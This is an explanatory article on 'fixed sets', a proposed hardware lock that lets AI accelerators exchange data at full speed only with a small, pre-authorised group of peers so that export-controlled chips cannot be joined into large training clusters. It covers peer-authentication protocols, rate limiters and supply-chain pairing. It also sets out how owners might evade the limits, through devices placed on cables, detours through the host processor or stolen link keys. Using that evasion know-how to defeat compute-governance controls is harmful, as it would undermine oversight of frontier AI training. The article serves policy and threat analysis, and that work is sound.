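# Fixed sets of AI chips: locking accelerators to a small group of approved peers

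## What is a fixed set of AI chips, and what is it meant to prevent?

A fixed set is a group of AI chips designed to exchange data at full speed only with each other. The design deliberately slows data moving between the group and anything outside it, including other fixed sets. The owner of a fixed set could run finished AI models on it and train small ones, but wiring hundreds of sets together would do little to help them train a model as large as those of the leading AI companies. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, named the idea in a working paper in January 2024. It remains a proposal, with no known product or prototype. Several authors call the group a pod.

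### Why training needs fast links

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor made for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally made to draw images on screens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training AI systems.

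Training is the stage at which chips run data through a model, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large language model has billions of parameters. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the parameters stay fixed and the chips compute an answer to each request. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, and practitioners measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. One inference request takes very little compute by comparison, although an operator may run a great many copies of a model at once.

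The largest training runs need far more chips than fit in one cabinet. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a data-centre GPU, as an example of what a frontier developer uses. Those chips have to act as one machine, and the reason lies in how training works. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, K groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and work through different portions of the data. At each step group k computes a gradient, g_k, which is a list containing one correction for every parameter. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the same correction:

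θ_new = θ_old − η · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K) / K

Here θ is the parameters and η is the step size. Averaging combines the work of the K groups into a single training run. Without it, the owner would end up with K different models, each trained on only a fraction of the data. In the standard method, no group can start the next step until it receives the average, and a run has many thousands of steps, so slow links leave expensive chips idle.

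The amount of data is large because a gradient contains one correction for each of the model's parameters. At two bytes per correction, a model with 70 billion parameters produces a gradient of 140 gigabytes at every step.

Chips also exchange data within each copy of the model, because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Developers split it across several chips, which pass intermediate results to each other many times in each step. The same is true of inference, so an operator who doesn't train models may still need dozens of chips with fast links between them. During inference, however, the data entering and leaving such a group is mostly the text of users' requests and the model's answers. Traffic into and out of a group therefore grows with the number of parameters in training but with the amount of text in inference, and the proposal for fixed sets relies on this difference.

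Data centres already connect their chips in two tiers. Within a server or rack, short and very fast links join a limited number of chips into what engineers call a scale-up domain. According to the policy journal American Affairs, an H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second. Between racks, a scale-out network such as InfiniBand connects far more chips at a much lower speed per chip. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) gives two reasons why scale-up domains have stayed small: faster electrical signals over copper either travel less far or use more energy, and a chip's outside connections have to fit along its edge, where memory already takes up much of the space. The optical links it describes would ease these limits and allow scale-up domains of more than 1,152 GPUs.

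Physics and cost already create a boundary between fast and slow connections among chips. This boundary does not prevent large training runs, because the slower network is still fast enough to carry the gradients. A fixed set would impose a boundary deliberately and make connections to chips outside the set far slower than current engineering requires.

### The number of chips and the speed outside

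Two parameters define a fixed set: N, the number of chips inside it, and B, the speed of communication with everything outside. O'Gara and colleagues describe a predefined group of chips with high-bandwidth connections inside the group and severe limits on communication with other devices, which makes it hard to combine several groups for large-scale training. Sastry and colleagues similarly describe unrestricted bandwidth between a pre-authorised number of chips and drastically less to anything else. A chip would use cryptography and firmware to distinguish its authorised peers from other devices.

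The effects of N and B depend on each other. N limits the size of the machine an owner can run at full speed, but only if B is low enough to stop several sets from working as one. And if N is large enough for a frontier training run, a single set can do the run whatever the value of B.

Two suggested values for B differ by a factor of 8,000. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports a proposal to limit communication outside the authorised group to less than 1 gigabyte (8,000 megabits) per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspired by the RAND paper, gives an example in which a group of 128 chips has an outside link of 1 megabit per second, where a standard link would carry 400 gigabits per second. The table shows how long one 140-gigabyte gradient would take to cross a single link at each speed.

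| Link | Speed | Time for one gradient of 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Fast link between neighbouring H100s | 900 GB/s | under half a second |
| Standard data-centre network link | 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) | 2.8 seconds |
| Higher suggested outside limit | 1 GB/s | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Lower suggested outside limit | 1 Mb/s | 13 days |

This arithmetic is rough, because real systems use many links at once and can compress what they send or send it less often. The definition also leaves unclear whether B applies to each chip or to the whole set, and a rule would need to specify which. If each of 128 chips may send 1 gigabyte per second outside the set, and each sends its own share of the gradient, the whole gradient leaves in little more than a second. If the limit is 1 gigabyte per second for the entire set, the same transfer takes the 2 minutes and 20 seconds shown in the table.

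Nobody has settled how large the group should be or how much outside bandwidth it should have. O'Gara and colleagues list both among their open research questions, and Sastry and colleagues say the best limit for external communication needs more research. According to Ansari, the literature contains no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing, such as climate simulation.

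A simpler rule would put the same bandwidth cap on every chip, regardless of what it connects to. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes between capping the bandwidth between chips and fixing the number of chips that may communicate, though it uses "fixed set" loosely enough to cover both. A uniform cap slows the links between neighbouring chips, which inference on a large model depends on. A cap tight enough to obstruct training across thousands of chips would therefore also obstruct a buyer who only wants to run a model on sixteen. Neither a fixed set nor the main rival proposal, the adjustable cap, slows these links. The adjustable cap limits how many chips may connect without naming which ones, and an authority can raise or lower the limit after the sale. A fixed set lacks that flexibility, but it also has no standing channel through which someone could send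 a chip forged permission to connect to more chips.

### Origin in the American export controls

On 25 October 2023 the United States tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls, issued the rule (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It also asked for comments on technical solutions that would stop buyers from using controlled chips "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" (quoted in Sastry and colleagues) to train large dual-use foundation models with capabilities of concern. Dual-use foundation models are general-purpose models with both civilian and military applications. The bureau later extended the comment deadline to 17 January 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

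RAND's working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith, Lennart Heim and three others, is dated the following day. Its subtitle begins "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items" and includes 3A090 and 4A090, the classification numbers under which the export rules list advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. "Exempt" refers to the feature's purpose. A manufacturer was meant to be able to add it to a chip in order to sell the chip where the controls would otherwise forbid the sale or require a licence.

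RAND's summary of the paper, copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes two mechanisms that could limit the uses of high-performance chips designed in the United States. It also lists an analysis of the threats to such mechanisms, the ways an attacker might compromise them, and the protection designers could add. Ansari describes both mechanisms, which are the fixed set and offline licensing. Under offline licensing, a GPU falls to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires without being renewed. Offline licensing limits how much work a chip may do before its owner needs a new licence, whereas a fixed set restricts only which other chips it can work with.

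It is not entirely clear how much of the idea came from RAND. O'Gara and colleagues, including the same Gabriel Kulp, credit the RAND paper with introducing the concept. But Ansari traces the proposed bandwidth limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside a pre-authorised group to the bureau's request for comments, which would make that part of the idea some months older than the RAND paper. These accounts could both be true if the government suggested a bandwidth limit and RAND turned it into a named mechanism with a threat analysis.

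Less than a month after the RAND paper, Sastry and colleagues, with Heim as one of the lead authors, discussed the same idea in a broader study. It is the first of their four illustrative ways to enforce rules through computing hardware, under the heading of "compute caps" and physical limits on chip-to-chip networking. They argue that limits built into hardware stay with the chip wherever it goes and whoever owns it, and are harder to remove than software. But they call technically enabled enforcement in general "highly speculative", say its feasibility and robustness are unproven, and offer their examples as directions for investigation. They also disagree among themselves about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

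### What the proposal is meant to prevent

One purpose of a fixed set is to stop a buyer from joining many weaker chips into a supercomputer. Export controls set performance thresholds for individual chips, but ten permitted chips, each a tenth as fast as a forbidden one, can match its nominal speed if the links between them are good enough. Ansari lists the inability to stop restricted parties from aggregating lower-performance chips as a weakness of the present controls. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service. With a fixed set, the regulator could judge the group as a unit, because the group is the largest machine that the chips can form at full speed.

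The other purpose is to cap the compute that can go into one training run, even when the chips themselves are as fast as any on the market. The compute C of a run on a single set is

C = N × P × u × T

where P is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u is the fraction of that speed which the chips achieve in practice, and T is the duration of the run in seconds. A fixed set holds N constant. It does nothing about T, so strictly speaking it caps the rate of computation and leaves the total to the owner's patience, and it does nothing about P, which rises with every generation of chips. The same N would thus permit a larger run each time a manufacturer brought out a faster product. This is perhaps the best reason for the advice in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* to use such limits only together with mechanisms that track or limit total compute over time. The same paper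 doubts the long-term value of the approach altogether, because methods of training over slow links are improving.

The two purposes call for different values of N. A regulator worried about weaker chips could allow a larger N, since each chip contributes less. A regulator who wants to let fast chips be sold widely for inference needs an N large enough to hold the biggest models in use but small enough to keep training runs modest. Such an N may not exist, or may stop existing as models grow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 128 chips in its example to allow efficient inference, and notes that a small enough group would also prevent inference with large models.

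O'Gara and colleagues also see a use for fixed sets in verification. A developer reporting a training run's compute to an inspector might leave out some of the chips. Limits on which chips can connect would help the inspector establish how large the cluster was and whether the report is complete.

A fixed set would not restrict how many chips somebody owns. A company with 800 sets of 128 chips would have 102,400 chips, about as many as the frontier developers in the example above, and could use all of them at once to serve millions of users. The lock also does not distinguish harmful workloads from harmless ones. Any computation that fits inside one set runs at full speed, including dangerous uses of a model that someone else has trained. Supporters would regard this as an advantage. Sastry and colleagues argue that networking limits could reduce some of the trade-offs of denying chips to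 whole countries or companies, since buyers would keep most of what the hardware can do. They add that the limits could hurt unrelated work that also needs many connected chips, and that designers should exempt consumer products.

### State of development

According to Ansari's April 2026 survey of twenty hardware mechanisms, the H100's NVLink connections already provide fast communication inside a group, but the enforced restriction on traffic to the outside "does not yet exist". The survey rates chip-level networking limits "speculative", the lowest of its four grades, reserved for concepts without a clear path to implementation.

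The overview table in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives a shorter estimate for fixed-set mechanisms, less than a year, but the two estimates largely cover different measures. A government could impose limits on the building instead of the chip, for example by requiring data centres to use slow cables or to keep groups of chips physically apart, and these measures could come quickly. Limits inside the chip would, according to the same paper, take several years of research and require the cooperation of manufacturers. Ansari makes the same distinction and rates external limits on cluster size as a near-term possibility. The design in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also avoids new chips. It uses special networking equipment with a physical switch between the slow rate and the normal one, so that an inspector can see the setting.

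Such measures work with existing chips, but only at the site where they are installed. If the owner moves the chips elsewhere and connects them with ordinary cables, the limit no longer applies. An exporter with no inspectors at the buyer's site would need the restriction built into the chip itself, and nobody is known to have made such a chip.

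## How would a chip recognise its peers and slow down everyone else?

A lock built into the chip needs a test that distinguishes the chip's peers from all other devices, and a limiter that slows any traffic that fails the test. Both kinds of mechanism are common elsewhere. A web browser checks the identity of a bank's site before sending a password, and internet providers limit customers to the speed they pay for. In those cases, the owner of the equipment usually wants them to work. But the owner of a fixed set has possession of the chips, cables and software, and may be the person the lock has to restrain.

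O'Gara and colleagues describe the mechanism briefly. A hardware root of trust protects the connections between authorised peers, and the chips should check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any. Standard cryptography covers most of the remaining steps.

### From power-on to full speed

AI chips already have a root of trust, the small protected part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks its firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused onto each GPU to establish its identity, and a start-up check that runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. (Hopper is the generation of the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.) A fixed set would depend on this check, because the firmware would probably contain the rules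 about peers, and an owner who could load altered firmware could delete them.

The cryptographic identity is a pair of keys. The chip keeps the private key inside the root of trust and gives out the public key. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. Every chip in the set stores a list of its peers' public keys, which somebody writes to the chip between manufacture and use. The list can hold a 32-byte fingerprint of each key instead of the full key, so a chip in a set of 72, the number of GPUs in one of NVIDIA's current racks, would need only 71 × 32 = 2,272 bytes.

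When the machine starts, any two chips A and B could go through this exchange:

1. A sends B a random number that it has never used before, and B sends one to A.
2. Each chip creates a temporary pair of keys for the session. It signs the other chip's random number together with its own temporary public key and a fingerprint of its stored list, and sends the result back.
3. Each chip checks the signature against its list, and checks that the other chip has the same list.
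4. Each chip combines its own temporary private key with the other's temporary public key. Both calculations give the same number, which becomes the link key and never crosses the cable.
5. Both chips load the link key into the encryption circuits at their ports. Traffic under that key runs at full speed, and everything else passes through the limiter.

The random numbers prevent an attacker from replaying an old exchange as a new one. Signing the temporary key prevents an outside device from forwarding A's challenge to the real B, returning B's correct answer, and then taking over the connection. If B's signed answer includes its temporary public key, only A and B can compute the link key, so the outside device cannot decrypt the traffic it receives.

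In a set of 72 chips, each chip takes part in 71 of these exchanges, one with each peer, for a total of 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556. If each exchange took a tenth of a second, a chip would need about seven seconds at each start to complete all 71.

Chips need to compare their lists because a limit on each chip's peers does not by itself limit the size of the cluster. If each chip could have 71 peers and the lists could overlap, chip A could connect to B, B to C, C to D and so on, forming a machine of any size. Google connects its own AI chips, called TPUs, in a similar way, using a grid where each chip has direct links to only a few others. If every chip accepts only peers with an identical list, the groups cannot overlap. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) includes this condition in a cluster-size rule based on RAND's fixed set, requiring all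 the chips to verify with one another that they agree on the membership.

### Three ways to guard the link afterwards

The simplest option is to stop at step 3. The chips check each other against the stored list at start-up and then exchange ordinary unencrypted data. This adds no circuits to the data path and no delay once the machine is running, and it would stop a buyer who just plugged in extra chips. But the chips verify their peers only during the check, so the owner could install a small switching device on the cable that passes the start-up messages to the real peer and then sends the traffic elsewhere. Repeating the check whenever a link goes down would not help, because the device can redirect traffic without interrupting the link.

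Continuous encryption removes this weakness. The sending chip encrypts every block of data and attaches a tag, a short code that only a holder of the key can compute. An outsider on the cable can neither read the blocks nor insert new ones, so how the owner wires the machine no longer matters much. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting everything that leaves a high-performance AI chip and limiting the number of connected chips by controlling who receives the decryption keys.

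The usual algorithm for this is AES-GCM, and its cost is fairly easy to estimate. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, assume about 75 simple operations per byte, of which 50 are for encryption and the rest for the tag. An H100's NVLink connections to its neighbours carry up to 900 gigabytes per second, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. The share of the chip's computing power needed is therefore

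900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

The same calculation gives 0.5 per cent for the chip's 128-gigabyte-per-second connection to its host processor. Petrie and Aarne offer these as order-of-magnitude figures for computing power, energy or board space, and dedicated circuits might need less.

The added delay can be very small. AES-GCM encrypts data by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which a circuit can generate before the data arrive. The tag takes longer, but the chip can send it separately. Two blocks under the same key must never use the same nonce, a number that sets the starting point of the stream, because a single repetition could let an attacker work out the secret key.

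Encryption also protects data only on the cable, whatever the algorithm. The owner's program runs on the chip, where it can read the data and copy a gradient to any other port. Encrypting the links inside the set would therefore achieve little without a limiter on every other way out.

If full encryption proved too demanding, designers could use random checks instead. In the version by Petrie and Aarne, two devices privately share a key and a random seed when they set up a channel. The seed determines which blocks carry a genuine tag, perhaps one in N on average. The other blocks carry dummy tags that look the same, and the receiver verifies only some of the genuine ones. This reduces the work by a factor of about N, so with N at 100 the 3.4 per cent above becomes 0.03 per cent. The tag circuits would probably have to run all the time, because bursts of activity would reveal which blocks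 were genuine.

Random checks can catch bulk traffic even when the receiver verifies only a small share of the blocks. If it verifies a fraction q of them, an intruder who inserts m forged blocks escapes detection with probability (1 − q)^m. With one block in a thousand verified, an intruder has a 37 per cent chance of getting a thousand blocks through, but only about 1 chance in 22,000 of getting ten thousand through. A 140-gigabyte gradient cut into one-megabyte blocks is 140,000 blocks, so an intruder who sent one would almost certainly be caught. However, random checks don't keep the data secret, and anyone with a tap on the cable can copy them at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues expect occasional challenges to be less secure than encryption. Petrie and colleagues warn that such a scheme is more complex and more open to unexpected attacks, which seems right, because it depends heavily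 on the attacker not knowing when a check is due.

### How many keys, and what one theft exposes

The exchange above gives every pair of chips its own link key. A designer could instead give the whole set one shared key, or give each chip one key for everything it sends and share that key with its recipients. Petrie and Aarne choose a key per sender because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. A chip sending data to all 71 of its peers then encrypts it once, rather than 71 times as it would with pairwise keys.

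| Scheme for a set of 72 | Different keys in the set | Keys in each chip | What the theft of one chip's link keys exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key per pair | 2,556 | 71 | The 71 links of that chip, or 2.8% of all pairs |
| One key per sender | 72 | 72 | All traffic in the set, if every chip sends to every other |
| One shared key | 1 | 1 | All traffic in the set |

Storing 71 pairwise keys of 32 bytes each would take 2,272 bytes, the same as the list. The harder problems are the port circuits, which would have to switch among 71 keys at full speed, and communication from one chip to many.

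The last column of the table would be reason enough to choose pairwise keys if the aim were to protect trade secrets. In a fixed set, the concern is that a thief could use stolen keys to give an outside device a full-speed connection. With pairwise keys, stealing one chip's collection lets an outside device take that chip's place. The other 2,485 pairs are unaffected, and the set appears no larger than before. With a shared key, the thief can load the same key into any number of outside devices, and nothing in the encryption distinguishes them from members. Sender keys are nearly as bad in a set where all chips communicate with all others, because every chip holds everyone's key, and anyone who can use a sender's key to read messages can also use it to forge them. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this and suggest that chips occasionally use their private keys, which they never share, to sign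 a summary of what they have sent.

A shared key also makes the nonce problem harder, since no two of the 72 chips may ever choose the same number. Reserving a separate range for each chip would solve this. A sender key avoids the problem because only one chip encrypts with it.

A stolen link key works only until the next restart, but a thief who extracts the permanent private key from a chip's root of trust can impersonate that chip at every start-up under any of the three schemes. Even one false member could matter a great deal if it connected two sets. Renewing the shared secrets often would reduce the damage from stolen link keys. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) mentions continuous group key agreement as a way for security processors to authenticate one another's messages. In this protocol, group members keep replacing their common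 key, so an old one soon becomes useless.

### The limiter

A rate limiter can be a very simple circuit. It keeps a running credit, measured in bytes, which grows at the permitted speed B up to a maximum S:

credit after t seconds = min(S, earlier credit + B × t)

Sending a block uses credit equal to its size, and the block waits if there is too little credit. B sets the average speed, and S sets how much data can leave in one burst.

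Petrie and colleagues suggest averaging the limit over several days, so that an owner can move data onto a cluster quickly at the start of a job and off it at the end. The amount of data that can move in a burst depends on the limit, B. At 1 gigabyte per second, the higher of the two suggested limits, three days of unused allowance adds up to 259 terabytes, or about 1,850 gradients of 140 gigabytes. A training method that exchanges updates only occasionally could make good use of such bursts. At 1 megabit per second, three days of unused allowance is 32 gigabytes, less than a quarter of what the owner would need to load a 70-billion-parameter model.

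Limiting only the data leaving the set would ease the loading problem. A set that takes part in joint training has to send out its own contribution, so fast incoming traffic doesn't help if outgoing traffic is slow. This works only if the links inside the set are encrypted. If the chips relied on random checks instead, the owner could copy gradients from a tapped cable in one set and feed them into another through its fast incoming path.

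Petrie and colleagues offer two further exceptions. Data could leave at full speed if only the same cluster can decrypt them, which would allow fast backups. The limits could also be lifted while a chip runs a workload that a regulator has signed, such as inference on a model already known to be safe. The backup exception needs only the set's own keys, but the second exception relies on an outside authority, which brings back the risk of forged permission that a fixed set otherwise avoids.

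A limiter on a chip can measure only that chip's traffic. If a rule allows the whole set 1 gigabyte per second, the simplest solution is to give each of 72 chips a fixed share of about 14 megabytes per second. A chip that serves as the set's gateway would then be held to its own small share while the other chips' shares went unused. Sharing the allowance flexibly would require the chips to report their traffic to one another continuously, which would add design work and give attackers more to target.

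### Switches, host processors and network cards

Real machines have a good deal of equipment between the chips, which the description so far has left out. Petrie and Aarne describe NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs that connect to one another through nine NVLink switches in separate trays. Each pair of GPUs shares a host processor, which runs the operating system and supplies the data, and two network cards, which connect to other racks. Another network carries internet and storage traffic, and a separate one lets technicians monitor the hardware.

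O'Gara and colleagues point out that a host processor may have information only about its own server's connections, and that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A switch with 72 occupied ports cannot detect whether one of them leads, through another switch, to a thousand more chips. Management software does have information about the whole cluster, but the owner controls it, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it without creating easy ways around the limit. Data centres also use different network layouts and different suppliers' equipment. These are good reasons for the chips to check each other's identity directly, with end-to-end encryption, so that the check doesn't depend on information from the equipment between them.

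Some switches reduce traffic by adding up gradients as they pass through, but they cannot do this if the gradients are encrypted end to end. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such switches would have to become full members, with their own keys, to decrypt the data, compute and encrypt the result. In the rack described above, the list would grow from 72 chips to 81 devices, and the nine switches would need protection as strong as the chips'.

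Host processors create a more serious difficulty. If the limiter covers only the NVLink ports, the owner can send data from a GPU through its host to the GPUs of another set. O'Gara and colleagues expect this detour to slow training compared with direct links, but an H100's host connection runs at 128 gigabytes per second, so a 140-gigabyte gradient would cross it in just over a second. They suggest adding latency to the connection as a further deterrent.

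The route around the limit, through the host processor, is getting faster. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the host processor in the newest racks has a link of 1.8 terabytes per second to its GPUs, fourteen times the speed of the H100's host connection. NVIDIA made the link this fast so that the two kinds of chip can share memory. Limiting it to 1 gigabyte per second would disrupt normal work, because the host supplies everything the GPUs process.

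The alternative is to count the host processor as part of the set and place the limiter where data leave the server. The limiter would then have to cover all of the host's ports, and a host is a general-purpose machine with many connections. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray of an NVL72 has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. An owner could fit a network card in a slot that the limiter doesn't cover. Including the host and all its ports is still probably the only practical choice for current designs, because otherwise the limiter interferes with the machine's most important connection. This choice makes the lock a property of the whole server or rack.

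### What current chips already do

Much of the necessary cryptography is already commercially available because cloud customers want confidential computing, which protects their data and models from the machine's operator. The H100 has dedicated AES-GCM circuits to encrypt traffic to its host, but O'Gara and colleagues expected that NVLink ports would need their own circuits before several GPUs could do confidential computing together.

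For servers with eight H100s or H200s, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe. A customer's protected virtual machine includes all eight GPUs and four switches, but NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted to improve performance. The customer can obtain attestation, a signed statement of identity and state, for both the GPUs and the switches. This is close to checking a stored list at start-up, and it likewise leaves the cable unprotected after the check.

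Blackwell added the missing circuits. According to a reply in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, hardware in NVLink encrypts and decrypts at or near the full speed of the link. The feature took some time to reach customers. One user reported that NVLink did not appear when he enabled confidential computing on eight GPUs, and a later message confirms full NVLink encryption on eight-GPU B200 systems with a newer driver. A forum alone is weak evidence, but NVIDIA also states that its HGX B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing with NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs. It reports inference at up to 98 per cent of the unprotected speed, which is a best case from its own tests. These products make Ansari's April 2026 statement that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work across several of them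 out of date. The source for that statement was a report from before Blackwell's release.

With Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, the protected group has grown to a full rack. NVIDIA describes it as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment (a hardware-protected space for code and data) and gives the new NVLink's speed as 3.6 terabytes per second. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that these racks have entered production.

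Encrypting the connection to the host has been more awkward. In the older method, Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the processor and the GPU exchange encrypted data through an unprotected area of memory, which requires extra copying. The newer method encrypts data directly on the connection, but the GPU, the host processor and any switch between them must all support it. In June 2026, Tinfoil (2026), which publishes technical material on confidential computing, described software support, such as in the Linux kernel, as still to come. A fixed set that included its host processors would need this encryption to work reliably.

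The remaining gap between confidential computing and a fixed set is more about purpose than circuitry. Customers turn on confidential computing to protect their own data, but a fixed set restricts the data of the person using the chips, so encryption would have to be permanently on. The members would have to come from the stored list, whereas today they are whichever GPUs the operator assigns to a virtual machine. All other traffic would have to pass through a limiter. The first two changes look like matters of firmware and policy, though only the manufacturer could make them. The limiter has no counterpart in confidential computing, which doesn't need to slow any traffic.

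### The FlexHEG interconnect

The proposal closest to a complete design is a broader one called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. It would put each accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small auditable computer, the guarantee processor, that checks compliance with agreed rules. Petrie and Aarne describe its technical options in a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. They list limiting the number of GPUs in a training run, "similar to Fixed Set", as one use of encrypted connections.

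In the strongest version, a component called an interlock sits on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. This prevents the detour through the host, because there would be no second path. The designers also would not need to trust, or even fully understand, the inside of the accelerator.

To form a cluster, the operator first declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor identifies its recipients from this plan and obtains their public keys. It then generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption circuit on its outgoing path. It also encrypts a copy of the key for each approved recipient and sends the copies. The recipients decrypt them and load them into the circuits on their incoming paths. From then on, the accelerators exchange data under fast symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts.

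The source of the public keys largely determines the kind of lock. An external governance system can approve each request and send the keys, perhaps with limits on speed or time, which makes the lock closely resemble the adjustable cap. Alternatively, the guarantee processor can look the keys up in a table stored on the device. A fixed set is essentially this second version with a table that contains only the peers and that nobody can extend.

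The earlier report by Petrie and colleagues uses the same equipment to limit cluster size. Its chips communicate slowly with everything by default, and a user who wants a fast cluster asks a group of chips to form one. The chips then check the group's total speed, in FLOP per second, against a threshold, whereas a fixed set limits the number of chips. This means that fewer chips can join a cluster as chips get faster. If the threshold equalled the total speed of 72 of today's chips, a cluster could contain only 18 chips that were four times as fast. Unlike in a fixed set, users can also regroup the chips.

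FlexHEG is still mostly a design on paper. Petrie and colleagues mentioned work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, at under $5,000 per unit, but did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne suggest that building the interlock into a replacement network card would save time, because other companies could make the card without the accelerator designer's involvement. Modern network cards already encrypt up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, and Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers. The large cloud companies would have to replace network equipment that they designed for their own use, which Petrie and Aarne consider possible but costly.

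For a fixed set, such a card would be a natural place for the limiter, since it handles traffic to other racks. It could not guard the links inside a rack, because NVLink traffic never passes through the network card. NVLink in the Rubin generation is also 36 times as fast as the card's encryption. Checking peers at that speed requires circuits in the accelerator or its switches, so the company that makes them would have to cooperate.

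## When would the set be fixed, and how permanent could it be?

Pairing, the step that writes the list of peers into each chip, could happen anywhere between the chip factory and the buyer's data centre. Doing it early gives fewer people a chance to interfere, but doing it late makes the list more likely to name chips that end up in the same machine. The manufacturer also has to decide whether anyone may change the list afterwards, an important choice because chips break.

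### From the silicon wafer to the buyer

An AI chip begins as one of several dozen dies on a silicon disc called a wafer. Before cutting the wafer, the factory tests each die with probes, and it can write permanent settings into the die at the same time. The chip designer supplies the test program, and a contract manufacturer usually runs it. No later stage is as secure. The die has not yet left the factory, and according to Ansari, fewer than two dozen facilities were making chips below the 14-nanometre generation in 2023, few enough for a regulator to inspect.

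At wafer test, nobody knows which dies will become peers. Some will fail during packaging, others will turn out slower and go into a cheaper product, and most have no buyer yet. Suppose each die that passes has a 95 per cent chance of reaching a finished machine of the intended kind. A set of 72 dies chosen on the wafer would then have only a 2.5 per cent chance (0.95⁷²) of arriving complete. Even at 99 per cent per die, more than half of the sets would be missing at least one member.

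The factory can still give each chip its identity at this stage. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own pair of keys. Generating the keys outside the chip and copying them in is less secure, because it relies on everyone involved to delete the original. If the chip makes its own keys, the test equipment only has to read out the public key and enter it in a registry. Ansari describes registries that would track each chip from fabrication to destruction, and rates them as feasible in the near term. Whoever approves a set later could use the registry to check that 72 public keys belong to 72 real chips rather than to software imitating chips.

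Next, a packaging plant mounts the die on a base together with its memory. Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, so pairing single dies before this step would have paired the wrong units. After the final test, the plant knows which packages work, but most go into stock before being assigned to a particular machine. They may then pass through several companies, and some could go missing on the way. Petrie and Aarne point out that when a manufacturer adds governance hardware late, an attacker can divert some of the components first. Late pairing has the same weakness if an unpaired chip can communicate with any other at full speed. The obvious remedy is to switch on every chip's limiter before it leaves wafer test and allow full-speed links only after a valid pairing. Stolen stock would then be of little use for building a cluster.

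At board assembly, a contract manufacturer fits the packages to circuit boards. In servers with eight H100s, all eight sit on one board, so this is a natural time to pair them. Board assembly is too early to pair the 72 GPUs of an NVL72, because each tray holds only four of them.

The server builder assembles the trays, switches and cables in a rack, then runs the machine under load to find weak parts. This trial period, called burn-in, is important for fixed sets because new hardware can fail often. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which covers a small language model and the cluster of several thousand GPUs behind it, gives an initial failure rate of 2 per cent per day, later reduced to 0.1 per cent. If those rates are per eight-GPU server, nine servers (72 GPUs) would have a 28 per cent chance of running for a week without a failure at the first rate, and a 94 per cent chance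 at the second. Part of the improvement came from fixing recurring faults, so burn-in alone might achieve less. Even so, a builder who paired the chips before burn-in would have to undo many of the pairings within days.

After burn-in, the builder could read the public keys of all 72 chips and send them to the chip designer or a regulator. The designer or regulator would check each key against the registry, confirm that no chip already belongs to another set, and return a signed list. The chips would then verify and store the list. The builder would never hold the signing key. A dishonest builder could report working chips as burn-in failures and sell them unpaired, but with the limiter on by default, the buyer would still need a signature to connect them at full speed.

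The last opportunity to pair the chips is at the buyer's site, which would allow for damage in transport and for customers who design their own racks. However, the keys and the list would travel over a network that the buyer controls, and the exporter would no longer have possession of the chips. The policy proposal *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists "selling AI chips in fixed sets" among its possible mechanisms, which implies pairing before shipment. The most workable arrangement is probably to create each chip's identity at wafer test and the list after burn-in, while the builder still has the rack.

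### Fuses, physical variation and signed lists

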